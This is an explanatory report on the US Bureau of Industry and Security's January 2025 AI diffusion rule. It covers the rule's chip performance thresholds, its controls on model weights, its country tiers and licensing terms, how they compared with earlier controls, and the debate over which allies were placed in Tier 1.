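# Country Tiers and Compute Caps in the January 2025 US AI Diffusion Rule

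## What the rule controlled and how export licensing works

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI diffusion rule, was a United States regulation that required a license to send advanced AI chips to any country but relaxed that requirement depending on the country, company and quantity. Buyers in eighteen allied countries could import almost freely. Most other countries had a quota of computing power through 2027, and countries under a US arms embargo, including China, remained barred. The rule also introduced a control on the trained parameters of the largest AI models. The Biden administration issued it a week before leaving office. In May 2025, two days before companies were due to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, so exporters were never subject to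 the quotas.

### Why BIS wanted a license for the whole world

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. It had restricted AI chips since October 2022, but its earlier rules addressed a different danger. BIS judged that military and intelligence services in China and other countries of concern could do harm with even a small number of advanced chips, for example in weapons design or mass surveillance. The natural control for that danger is a list of places where the chips may not go, and the quantities sold elsewhere hardly matter.

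Developers train the most capable AI models on clusters of thousands of chips, and the computing power they use for their largest models has grown several-fold each year. In the 2025 rule, BIS concluded that it had to restrict exports of chips in quantities large enough to train such models, even to countries that had not raised concern before.

BIS based its argument partly on smuggling, writing that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips. It cited "credible open-source reporting" but named no case. BIS argued that a worldwide license requirement would show officials where large shipments went, who owned them and what they were for, and would let officials attach security conditions. This is a decent argument for paperwork and inspections, but a weaker one for capping an honest buyer in Portugal or India. BIS justified the caps more on grounds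 of timing. If the largest clusters and the most advanced models spread abroad in stages, it argued, there would be time to understand each generation and develop safeguards before it spread globally. BIS also expected the caps to push large buyers to apply for a pre-approved status that came with security obligations.

BIS had reasons to limit the controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers, treats American technological leadership as a national security interest in its own right, and BIS accepted that US developers might need to build large clusters abroad. BIS also did not restrict the use of models over the internet, so a bank in São Paulo could keep querying the best American model while the model and its chips stayed in Virginia.

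### The licensing terms

BIS's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, such as a resale. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014. The diffusion rule therefore mainly regulated where chips were located and who owned them. It addressed cloud rental by seeking commitments from chip buyers and by warning cloud companies about customers who might take a finished model abroad.

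The EAR list controlled items, each entry with its own code. AI chips fall under 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. Each entry also has a license requirement, which specifies the destinations for which an exporter needs a license. For the most powerful AI chips, the diffusion rule extended this requirement to every destination.

A license requirement only requires the exporter to apply for permission. A separate provision, the license review policy, gives officials their starting point for deciding. Under a presumption of approval, officials should grant the license unless they find a reason not to, while under a presumption of denial the applicant has to overcome the expectation of a refusal. BIS also used a stricter "policy of denial" for applications received after a country had used up its quota. An application for AI chips had to state the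 total computing power of the order and include a purchase order or a firm contract, which could be contingent on the license. The license would generally last one year.

The rule placed Canada and China under the same license requirement, but that requirement was separate from the policy for reviewing applications. The two countries differed in how officials would treat an application and in whether the exporter had to file one at all.

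A license exception lets an exporter ship without applying for a license, as long as the exporter checks that the shipment meets the exception's conditions and keeps records. Depending on the exception, BIS required a signed certification from the buyer, a limit on the buyer's total for the year, or a report on each large shipment. The exporter decides whether the conditions are met and is liable for mistakes, since an exporter who misreads them has shipped without a required license.

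Under a validated-end-user (VEU) authorization, BIS vets a buyer in advance and publishes its name in a supplement to the EAR. Suppliers can then send that buyer eligible items without a license for each order. A company that fails the vetting can still seek ordinary licenses. BIS opened this older program to data centers in October 2024, and the diffusion rule then split the data-center version in two. A universal authorization (UVEU) let a company based in an allied country build in many countries under one approval, and a national authorization (NVEU) covered one company in one country.

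### Why chips made abroad fall under American rules

Nvidia designs its chips in California, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures them. A chip shipped from Taiwan to a data center in Malaysia never enters the United States, but BIS claims authority over it through the foreign direct product rule, which extends the EAR to certain goods made abroad with American technology.

The rule covers a chip only if it meets two tests. First, the chip must be the direct product of specified technology or software that is subject to the EAR, or come from a plant that is itself the direct product of American technology or has a major component that is. A single American-derived machine on the production line can be enough, if it counts as a major component. The second test is where the chip is going, as far as the exporter knows. Before 2025 this test named particular groups of countries, which BIS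 replaced with the word "worldwide".

The leading chip factories all depend on American equipment or software, so the change gave BIS authority over practically every advanced AI chip in the world, whoever designed it. Without it, a worldwide license requirement would have left a large gap, because a chip made in Taiwan for a customer in Poland would not have been subject to the EAR.

An item can be subject to the EAR without requiring a license. BIS stated this explicitly for a companion provision in the same rule, which extended the EAR to any controlled model that a developer trains outside the United States on controlled chips. The ordinary license requirements determined whether the developer needed a license to move the model.

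### Which chips, and how BIS measures them

BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. Entry 3A090.a covers a chip that meets either of these thresholds:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more;
- a TPP of 1,600 or more together with a "performance density" of 5.92 or more.

A related entry, 4A090.a, covers computers and components that contain such chips. Other related entries cover chips and computers that are also on the control list for another reason, such as encryption. "Advanced AI chips" means all of these chips, computers and components.

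The rule's technical notes give the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each of these operations multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and together they make up most of the arithmetic in an AI model. Manufacturers conventionally count each one as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. In practice, one can therefore multiply the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers involved.

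Nvidia's H100, the standard AI training chip when officials were drafting the rule, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying that by the bit length, 8, gives a TPP of about 15,832, more than three times the 4,800 threshold. A server with eight H100s has a total TPP of roughly 126,700. Because BIS wrote all the quotas in TPP, dividing any of them by about 15,800 converts it to "H100-equivalents".

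Chips run faster on shorter numbers, and the bit length in the formula offsets this. In the example given in the notes, 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits both come to 4,800. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts. BIS uses the speed for dense matrices, not the figure about twice as high that Nvidia advertises for the H100 on "sparse" matrices, where the chip skips some of the zeros. TPP measures only peak arithmetic speed, so a quota written in TPP doesn't account for memory or the links between chips, which make a large difference to how well a cluster trains a model.

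Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, counting only the parts made with modern, non-planar transistors. This measure keeps sellers from avoiding the first threshold by offering smaller chips of the same quality and having customers buy more of them. For example, a data-center chip with a TPP of 2,400 and an area of 400 square millimeters has a density of 6.0 and falls under 3A090.a. With the same TPP and an area of 600 square millimeters, its density would be 4.0, and it would fall under a milder entry, 3A090.b, for which BIS kept a license requirement limited to certain country groups. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as gaming cards, fall under neither entry if their TPP is below 4,800.

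### Controlled model weights

BIS created a new entry, 4E091, to control the unpublished weights (parameters) of AI models trained with at least 10^26 mathematical operations. The entry excludes models trained with less computing than it would take to match the best published model, and models derived from published weights with only limited further training.

The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that a model learns in training. They hold most of its value, and a thief can copy them, which isn't possible with chips. In BIS's worked example for counting operations, training takes six operations per parameter for each item of data. By that formula, a model with a trillion parameters crosses 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion items (6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13). Developers who train heavily on another model's output may have to add the operations used to train that model, so that they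 cannot stay under the threshold by splitting one large training run into two smaller ones.

In January 2025, BIS knew of no published model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the exclusion for models weaker than the best published one did not yet affect the threshold. As open models grew, the exclusion could have raised the effective threshold. The threshold could not fall, because BIS specified that more efficient training methods would not lower it. Licensing was stricter for weights than for chips. Officials would apply a presumption of denial to any recipient based outside the allied countries, with no quota like the one for chips. Companies based in allied countries could use a license exception if they met security requirements.

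### From a shipment to an authorization

The terms for a chip export depended on the chip, the destination country, the location of the buyer's headquarters, and the amount of computing power involved. Together, these determined which authorization the exporter could use. For an order of 1,000 H100s for a data center in Warsaw, the exporter would know the chip and the country and could calculate the order's computing power, but would also need to know where the buyer was headquartered.

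The H100 is far above the 3A090.a threshold, so the worldwide license requirement applied. If the chip had fallen under 3A090.b, the older country groups would have applied, and the exporter would not have needed a license to ship it to a Polish buyer in Poland.

The next step was to check the destination, which the rule placed in one of three groups that commentators called tiers. Tier 1 was the list of allies, Tier 3 was Country Group D:5 (the EAR's list of arms-embargoed countries) plus Macau, and Tier 2 was everyone else. Poland was on neither list, so it fell into Tier 2. If the data center had been in Berlin and the buyer German, a license exception would have covered the order. An order for Shanghai would have faced a presumption of denial.

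BIS considered both the data center's address and where the buyer or its ultimate parent was based. If a Chinese group owned the Warsaw data center, the presumption of denial applied even though the site was in Poland. An American cloud company could apply for a universal authorization, which would let it build there without a separate license for each order.

Whether the exporter needed a license then depended on the size of the order. An order of 1,000 H100s, about 15.8 million TPP, qualified for an exception for small orders, provided that the buyer had not already used up its allowance for the year. An order of 10,000 H100s, or 158 million TPP, was too large for that exception. The exporter would have needed a license, with a presumption of approval until Poland's national quota ran out and a policy of denial afterwards. A Polish company with larger plans could also apply for a national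 authorization, which carried its own, much higher allowance and did not draw on the country's quota.

### Dates and present legal status

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, and appeared in the Federal Register two days later. Companies did not have to comply until May 15, 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave them until January 15, 2026, to meet some of the security requirements. But the license exceptions and authorizations were available from publication so that companies able to move quickly could use them, according to the bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). On May 13, 2025, BIS announced that it intended to rescind the rule and would publish a formal notice, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2025). In the meantime, Under Secretary of Commerce Kessler instructed the bureau not to enforce it.

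The rule's text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally removed most of it on November 19, 2026, through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule survive, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). At the end of 2026, exporters need a license to send advanced AI chips to the country groups that BIS covered in 2023, to companies based in China or another embargoed country wherever they operate, and to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. American-owned buyers in those five countries are exempt. Exporters also need a license for chips going to any data center that gives companies based in embargoed countries or Macau remote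 access to more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s. The policy toward China has loosened in one respect. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips up to roughly the class of Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

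## The country-group licensing of October 2023

Before the diffusion rule, an exporter needed a license to send advanced AI chips to about 45 destinations and could ship to most buyers elsewhere without one. BIS had imposed the license requirement on exports to China in October 2022, extended it to other countries in October 2023, and in October 2024 offered trusted data centers a way to receive chips without individual licenses.

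### The October 2022 controls on China

On October 7, 2022, BIS released a rule that required a license to send advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, to China. It also restricted exports of the machines used to make advanced chips. Without this second restriction, Chinese companies that could no longer buy the chips would have bought the machines and made their own.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not ask for public comments first. It received 43 relevant submissions afterwards and answered them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS told companies that had wanted more time that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking tools and stockpile parts for supercomputers.

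The 2022 rule left two gaps, one of them technical. The original entry 3A090 covered only chips that were fast at arithmetic and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links, and sold them to China legally. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-rate condition and adopted tests of total processing performance and performance density, which the diffusion rule later kept. The H800 was nearly as fast at arithmetic as the H100, so it now needed a license too.

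The other gap was geographic. By 2023 the license requirement covered China and Macau, but a distributor could still send H100s to Dubai or Almaty without a license. Moving them on to China would have been illegal, but BIS could enforce that only if it found out. A Chinese company could also use the chips without bringing them into China by building its data center abroad.

### Which countries BIS added in 2023

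From November 17, 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a license for AI chips going to any destination in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the destination was also in A:5 or A:6. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) list these groups in a table, and a country can appear in several of them. According to BIS, countries are in D:1 because of concerns about national security, in D:4 because of concerns about the spread of missile technology, and in D:5 because they are under a US arms embargo. Partners in A:5 and A:6 qualify for a license exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, with wider terms for A:5.

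BIS gave the risk of diversion to China and Macau as its reason for adding countries, and did not claim that Kazakhstan or Qatar would misuse the chips.

The group lists in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), as they stood on January 1, 2024, put 45 destinations under the license requirement. Of these, 23 were Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, China among them. The other 22 were countries with which the United States had ordinary or even close relations:

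- Group D:1 brought in the five Central Asian republics, along with Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia, Laos, Moldova, Mongolia and Vietnam.
- Group D:4 brought in the six Gulf monarchies (Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates), along with Egypt, Jordan and Pakistan.
- Yemen was in both groups.

Everywhere else, the destination itself didn't trigger a license requirement. There was no limit on quantity, so an exporter could send 50,000 H100s to a local company in Germany, Poland, India, Singapore or Malaysia without applying to BIS, as long as the exporter had no reason to think that a prohibited user or use was involved.

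The exclusion for A:5 and A:6 did very little to keep America's partners free of licensing. Poland and India were in A:5 and Singapore was in A:6, but none of the three was in D:1, D:4 or D:5, so they would have been free without it. Malaysia was in none of these groups. In the January 2024 lists, the exclusion changed the result only for Israel, which was in D:4, and Cyprus, which was in D:5. (Taiwan was also in Group D, but only in D:3, a column for chemical and biological concerns that the chip rule did not use.) The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2024) shows that by November 2024 Cyprus had left Group D and Nicaragua had joined it. Israel was then the only country for which the exclusion changed the result.

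The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had borrowed lists that officials drew up for other purposes, and they matched the risk of chip smuggling only loosely. A country's record on missile technology is weak evidence about whether its server distributors resell to buyers in Shenzhen. When BIS extended licensing to five more countries in November 2026, including Malaysia and Singapore, it described them as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The 2023 requirement had covered none of the five. Licensing in the Gulf would itself have given smugglers a reason to work through Southeast Asia, so the later extension doesn't show that BIS chose badly in 2023. But any short list of risky countries has the weakness that smugglers can move to countries not on it, which is one argument for the worldwide requirement that BIS adopted in 2025.

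### How officials reviewed applications

Officials reviewed license applications with a presumption of approval for the 22 countries outside Group D:5 and Macau, and with a presumption of denial for D:5 and Macau.

BIS also applied the presumption of denial to buyers anywhere in the world if their headquarters or ultimate parent was in a D:5 country or Macau. Every chip order from Abu Dhabi already needed a license, but a Chinese-owned buyer there was now likely to be refused one, while other buyers were likely to be approved. Orders from Frankfurt normally needed no license, but an order from a Chinese-owned buyer there now did if the exporter knew about the ownership. This was the first worldwide headquarters test in the chip controls. BIS said it wanted to stop companies from China and other embargoed countries from setting up cloud or data servers abroad and training AI models there.

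The test could add a license requirement but not remove one, so Microsoft, despite being American, needed a license for its own data center in the United Arab Emirates just as a local company would have. The diffusion rule changed this by giving companies from allied countries easier terms when they built data centers outside those countries. The 2023 test also did not cover cloud rental, so a Chinese developer could still rent computing time from a Malaysian-owned data center.

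To help companies further down the supply chain, BIS required exporters to print a chip's control entry on the commercial invoice, including whether it fell under 3A090.a or 3A090.b. A reseller in Dubai who received servers could then see that they needed a license before being shipped onward. BIS also extended the foreign direct product rule to the new country groups, so that the license requirement covered chips shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan. For some weaker chips, exporters could use an exception that required only advance notice to BIS.

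### Licensing in the Gulf

The Gulf states were the difficult case for export licensing. They were American security partners with the money and electricity for very large data centers, but some of their leading technology companies had close ties to China.

In August 2023, before the October rule, Nvidia disclosed in a securities filing that the US government had told it to obtain licenses for A100s and H100s going to certain customers and regions, including some countries in the Middle East. The October rule turned such instructions to individual companies into a published requirement.

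Saudi and Emirati buyers still waited for licenses on large orders despite the presumption of approval. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that officials had slowed licenses for large shipments of AI chips to the Middle East while they carried out a national security review. The presumption made approval more likely but did little to help buyers predict when it would come, and a company can't sensibly start building a data center without knowing when its chips will arrive.

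The US government did approve some exports. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, in April 2024. In December 2024 Axios reported that the government had approved chips for a data center that Microsoft ran in the Emirates, on condition that Microsoft keep out personnel from arms-embargoed countries. Microsoft said in November 2025 that its licenses from the Biden administration had allowed it to bring the equivalent of 21,500 A100s into the country. An A100 has a TPP of about 5,000, a little under a third of an H100's, so if Microsoft used TPP to calculate that figure, the total was equivalent to about 6,800 H100s.

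Case-by-case licensing let officials bargain for conditions while an application was open and look closely at the actual buyer, which a list of countries does not allow. But buyers could not plan around it, because each approval covered only one order and BIS had published no figure for how much computing power it would allow in the Emirates or anywhere else. The country quotas of 2025 were partly a response to this problem, since buyers could now see roughly how much was available and for how long.

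BIS was still making special arrangements for the Emirates in July 2026, when it moved the country from D:4 to A:5, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Under the 2023 formula, that move would have ended chip licensing for the whole country. BIS instead kept the requirement and exempted only Emirati government agencies and companies that it had approved by name, including certain American AI companies and their local subsidiaries. Two Emirati AI companies are on the approved list, but they must become US companies by April 6, 2027, or apply again. BIS estimated that the wider change in the country's status, which also affects goods such as military items and oil equipment, would save about 50 license applications a year and $950 in paperwork. The estimate does not include the cost of waiting for licenses.

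### The data-center program of October 2024

BIS tried to reduce the waiting by vetting data centers instead of each order. On October 2, 2024, it extended its validated-end-user program, previously limited to India and China, to data centers in other countries. The aim, according to the rule in the Federal Register (2024), was "quick and reliable" export. Data centers could apply if they were in a country that was not under an arms embargo but for which AI chips needed a license. In practice, that meant the Gulf, Central Asia and the rest of the 22.

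An applicant had to open up much of its business to the US government. BIS asked for:

- a list of current and potential customers, unless the law prevented the applicant from giving one;
- an account of any dealings with companies on US blacklists;
- plans for physical security, cybersecurity and the vetting of staff;
- an estimate of how much computing power each use would require;
- a plan for keeping prohibited suppliers and technology out of the building.

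A committee from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State reviewed the application and considered whether the host government had given the US government assurances about the safe and secure use of the chips. BIS told interested companies that their national governments would need to approach the Commerce and State Departments, so a company in Riyadh could not complete the process alone.

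If the committee agreed, BIS sent the company a letter listing the items it could receive and the conditions attached. The conditions could include inspections by American officials, a ban on access for people working for companies or countries of concern, and a limit on the computing power the data center could provide to them. The data center had to report to BIS twice a year. It could not pass the chips to another company without separate permission, and within the country it could move them only between its own approved sites. BIS set no general quota for the program and left the committee to fit the conditions to the risk of each project.

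This was a reasonable bargain for a large buyer, but BIS could offer it only where buyers already had to wait for licenses. A data-center company in Kuala Lumpur could buy all the H100s it wanted without a license, so it had no reason to hand over its customer list or admit American inspectors. To extend these security conditions to Malaysia, India or Poland, BIS first had to require licenses there.

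It did so a little over three months later. The diffusion rule's worldwide license requirement gave companies in those countries a reason to apply.

### What changed for an order of 5,000 H100s

The 2025 rule placed all 22 countries that had faced a presumption of approval in Tier 2, along with Poland, India, Malaysia and Singapore, which had needed no licenses at all. It tightened controls on these four, but its effect on countries such as the Emirates and Kazakhstan was mixed. Their buyers gained an exception for small orders and a published quota, but would face a policy of denial once that quota ran out.

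The Bureau of Industry and Security kept its strict terms for China in 2025. In January 2026 it loosened them for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as the H100. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the looser terms apply only to exports from the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan has to enter the United States before it can go to China under them.

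The table compares the two rules for an order of 5,000 H100s (about 79 million TPP) when the buyer and its ultimate parent are both based in the country named. The order is too large for the 2025 rule's exception for small orders.

| Destination | Relevant groups, January 2024 | Under the October 2023 rule | Under the January 2025 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | A:5 | No license | No license, if the buyer signs a certification and the exporter meets the terms of the exception for allies |
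| Poland | A:5 | No license | License, with a presumption of approval until the national quota runs out; no individual license if the buyer is a validated end user |
| India | A:5 | No license | Same as Poland |
| Malaysia | None | No license | Same as Poland |
| United Arab Emirates | D:4 | License, with a presumption of approval; from October 2024, no individual license for a validated data center | Same as Poland |
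| China | D:1, D:4, D:5 | License, with a presumption of denial | License, with a presumption of denial |

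## How the eighteen Tier 1 countries were chosen

BIS wrote a new list for the allies that could buy advanced AI chips almost freely, and called it Supplement No. 5 to Part 740 of the EAR. Paragraph (a) has nineteen entries:

- In the Nordic region: Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden.
- Elsewhere in Europe: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Spain, Italy, Germany, Belgium and the Netherlands.
- In Asia and the Pacific: Australia, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan.
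- In North America: Canada and the United States.

Commentators count eighteen countries because they leave out the United States. BIS had to include it on the list because the license exception for allies also depended on where the buyer's ultimate parent was based. If the United States had not been listed, Microsoft's data centers in Germany would not have qualified for the exception.

### The two stated criteria

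The Bureau of Industry and Security called the listed destinations "low-risk" and gave two criteria for them: the government had taken measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technologies, and the destination had an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI in ways that served the shared security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies.

BIS published no scores or thresholds for either criterion. It did not say which measures against diversion counted, or where any of the excluded countries had fallen short. This lack of detail is in tension with the demand in its governing statute, quoted at the start of the same document, for rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely".

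BIS also worded the second criterion in two ways. The first version refers to shared security interests. The second, six pages later in the part of the rule on model weights, describes the ecosystem as one where firms would use AI for activities with "significant economic benefits". BIS listed the same countries after both. The difference hardly matters for most of them, but Ireland fits the economic wording much better than the security wording because it is militarily neutral and hosts the European operations of many American technology companies.

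BIS wrote that exporting advanced models, or the means to produce them, carried some risk of theft or diversion even when the destination was an ally with a robust export control system. The criteria therefore distinguish the listed countries from others by degree of risk, and BIS did not say how much risk would disqualify a country.

### Comparing the list with alliances and control regimes

One way to look for the missing standard is to compare the list with groups of countries that already existed.

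The Tier 1 list matches NATO membership poorly. BIS listed 13 of the alliance's 32 members, counting the United States, and left the other 19 in Tier 2, including Poland, the three Baltic states, Portugal, Greece and Turkey. Six of the listed destinations (Australia, Ireland, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan) are not in NATO.

BIS put 10 of the European Union's 27 members in Tier 1. The 17 in Tier 2 were all 13 countries that joined the EU in 2004 or later and four older members: Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal. The date of joining therefore predicts a country's tier better than membership does. But BIS never mentioned that date, and Spain was put in Tier 1 and Portugal in Tier 2 even though they joined on the same day in 1986.

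All five members of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, are on the list. The partnership is probably the best explanation for New Zealand, which has little chip industry. A month before the rule came out, Sam Winter-Levy, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), described a possible strategy of keeping the most advanced AI within a small club of American allies, which he said would certainly include the other four members. The partnership does not explain the remaining fourteen of the eighteen countries.

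Membership in export control regimes should match the diversion criterion more closely. The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement coordinate their controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Seventeen of the eighteen Tier 1 countries belong to it. The exception is Taiwan, whose disputed status keeps it out of most international bodies. But Poland, Portugal, Austria, Switzerland, India and Russia are also members, and none of them is in Tier 1. Membership may have been almost a requirement, which would explain the absence of Israel and Singapore, neither of which belongs, but it cannot have been enough on its own.

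Country Group A:5 is the most telling comparison, because BIS itself maintains this list of 37 of America's more trusted trading partners. Again every listed ally except Taiwan was a member, but so were 20 countries that BIS left out of Tier 1. BIS chose to write a shorter list even though it still used A:5 and the lower-ranking group A:6 elsewhere in the same rule. For example, when an exporter gave notice of a shipment of weaker chips to an embargoed country, BIS asked whether the user would be a company based in the United States or in a country in either group.

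The table sets out these memberships for the hardest cases, as they stood in January 2025.

| Destination | NATO | EU | Wassenaar | Country Group | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Yes | Yes | Yes | A:5 | 1 |
| Poland | Yes | Yes | Yes | A:5 | 2 |
| Portugal | Yes | Yes | Yes | A:5 | 2 |
| Ireland | No | Yes | Yes | A:5 | 1 |
| Austria | No | Yes | Yes | A:5 | 2 |
| Switzerland | No | No | Yes | A:5 | 2 |
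| Taiwan | No | No | No | A:6 | 1 |
| Israel | No | No | No | A:6 | 2 |
| Singapore | No | No | No | A:6 | 2 |

Spain has the same memberships as Poland and Portugal, Ireland the same as Austria, and Taiwan the same as Israel and Singapore, but of these countries only Spain, Ireland and Taiwan are in Tier 1. No combination of the four memberships could have produced the list, so BIS must have weighed something else.

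### Chip makers and AI industries

A country's role in making chips explains some of the choices that the memberships don't. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) singled out Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan as partners with key roles in the AI supply chain. Taiwan manufactures the most advanced chips, South Korea makes the fast memory used with them, and Japanese and Dutch companies build much of the machinery that chip factories need.

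The United States also had a practical reason to keep these four content. Its controls on China work much better if Japan and the Netherlands restrict their own sales of chipmaking machines. In May 2025, the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* warned that restricting chip sales to close allies could lead those two governments to refuse further cooperation or roll back their existing restrictions. A cap on the Netherlands, meant to prevent diversion to China, could therefore have made it easier for China to buy chipmaking machines.

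US dependence on a country's chip industry explains Taiwan's place in Tier 1 fairly well. Israel and Singapore, which were left out of Tier 1, also have chip factories, but the United States could replace their output more easily than TSMC's. Dependence doesn't explain why Spain and New Zealand were included. It also doesn't clearly explain why Ireland was included and Israel was not, since both have large Intel factories.

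The strength of a country's existing AI industry explains the list less well. France, Britain and Canada fit, but BIS left out Israel, Singapore and Switzerland, which all have stronger AI industries than New Zealand, and India, which has far more software engineers than most of the listed countries. Economic size doesn't fully explain the list either. It could explain why BIS included Spain but not Portugal, but Poland was left out even though its economy is larger than those of Belgium, Sweden and Ireland, which were all listed.

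The explanations work better in combination, since the Five Eyes, the four chip partners and the larger or northern countries of Western Europe include nearly all eighteen countries. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, gave a similar summary in ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, describing the group as "mostly NATO allies, Five Eyes, and Ireland". Ireland needs its own mention because it belongs to neither NATO nor the Five Eyes. Widening the European category to "close Western allies" would include Ireland, but would make it hard to explain the exclusion of Portugal, a founding member of NATO.

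### What officials and analysts said about the selection

On a call with reporters the day the rule was released, administration officials said that the exempted allies already had strong rules for protecting AI technology, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Officials Defend New AI Chip Controls, Say Trump Could Make Changes*. National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan said the rule would keep the training of the most advanced AI in America or "in the jurisdictions of our closest allies". In the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, he referred to "closely allied countries". Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo conceded that "no rule is perfect" and expected the next administration to make changes after reading the public comments.

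In these statements, officials did not explain why any particular country was included in Tier 1 or left out. They also did not separate being a close ally from enforcing export controls well, although a country can do one without the other, and they did not say which had decided the doubtful cases.

In *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (Frazier, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a podcast recorded two days after the rule's release, Heim said he could not speak to how officials had chosen the countries, but he pointed to each country's own export controls and to the security guarantees between it and the United States. Janet Egan, of the Center for a New American Security, gave much the same two factors.

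Egan also praised the government for its openness, since it normally makes national security decisions about technology in private. That praise applies to the licensing terms but much less to the country list, which BIS published without publishing its reasoning.

The most developed guess came from Barath Harithas at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, Harithas inferred that the United States applied an unofficial "secondary filter" to its allies. He thought it wanted partners whose reexport controls and enforcement closely resembled its own, and that even a dependable ally could fail for lack of institutional capacity or rigor. On this reading, the United States left out Portugal and Greece because it doubted their enforcement.

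The theory is plausible, and it fits the criterion on diversion. EU members share a common regulation on exports of sensitive goods, but national authorities issue and enforce the licenses, so enforcement can vary widely between members. However, Harithas offered no evidence about enforcement in particular countries, and some of the supporting explanations are weaker. Harithas attributed Switzerland's exclusion from Tier 1 partly to its neutrality, but Ireland is also neutral and was included. Harithas also wrote that US officials had flagged some partners in Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe as diversion risks. Other accounts agree about Southeast Asia, but the Carnegie Endowment's May 2025 article described the whole EU, including Poland and Portugal, as a low smuggling risk, along with Switzerland and Israel.

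The Diplomat published another theory, that the eighteen were the allies that had explicitly aligned with Washington on China, especially on export controls. This fits Japan and the Netherlands, but it is hard to see what Spain or New Zealand had done about chips and China that Poland, which was left out of Tier 1, had not.

The best of these guesses is still that countries were chosen for how well they enforce controls, with some allowance for diplomacy. Putting Japan, France or Canada under a quota would have badly damaged relations, whatever the state of their customs services, and officials may have judged that angering Portugal was an acceptable risk. If so, they seem to have underestimated the reaction in Poland. Small Wars Journal (2025) described the negative response there as surprising, and Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025) quoted a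 government official who called the restrictions "a long-term problem" for the development of the country's AI sector.

### The split in the EU's single market

Goods and services move freely within the EU's single market, and a company from one member state can set up in another. But BIS gave ten member states almost unlimited access to chips and set quotas for the other seventeen. Egan said the European Commission had complained about the effect on its single market, and Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* described the rule as "fracturing the EU's internal market".

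A German cloud company with data centers in Berlin and Warsaw could have bought 5,000 H100s for Berlin after signing a certification, but it would have needed US authorization to move half of them to Warsaw, even though there are no customs checks between the two countries. A Polish company that opened a data center in Berlin could not have used the exception for allies, because its headquarters were in Poland. An investor choosing between sites in Germany and Poland would therefore have had a reason to pick Germany unrelated to land, power or skills.

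Those who defended the rule, or at least thought the alarm exaggerated, replied that very little of this would happen in practice. Heim argued on the podcast that most countries had never planned to build a cluster of 100,000 chips, which costs billions of dollars, and would carry on as before. Even a critical commentary, Arab News' *America's AI iron curtain hurting allies*, conceded that most countries in Central and Eastern Europe could not yet fill their quotas. Each quota was worth about 50,000 H100s, so the seventeen EU members in Tier 2 could together have licensed about 850,000 through 2027, not counting what American cloud companies built there under their own authorizations.

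The rule would also have left the EU's single market in services largely intact. A company in Kraków could have rented H100s in Frankfurt or Dublin for almost any purpose, because the certification that the chips' owners signed ruled out only training models large enough to fall under the control on model weights. American export controls had also treated EU members differently before, since Cyprus was on the arms-embargo list for part of 2024.

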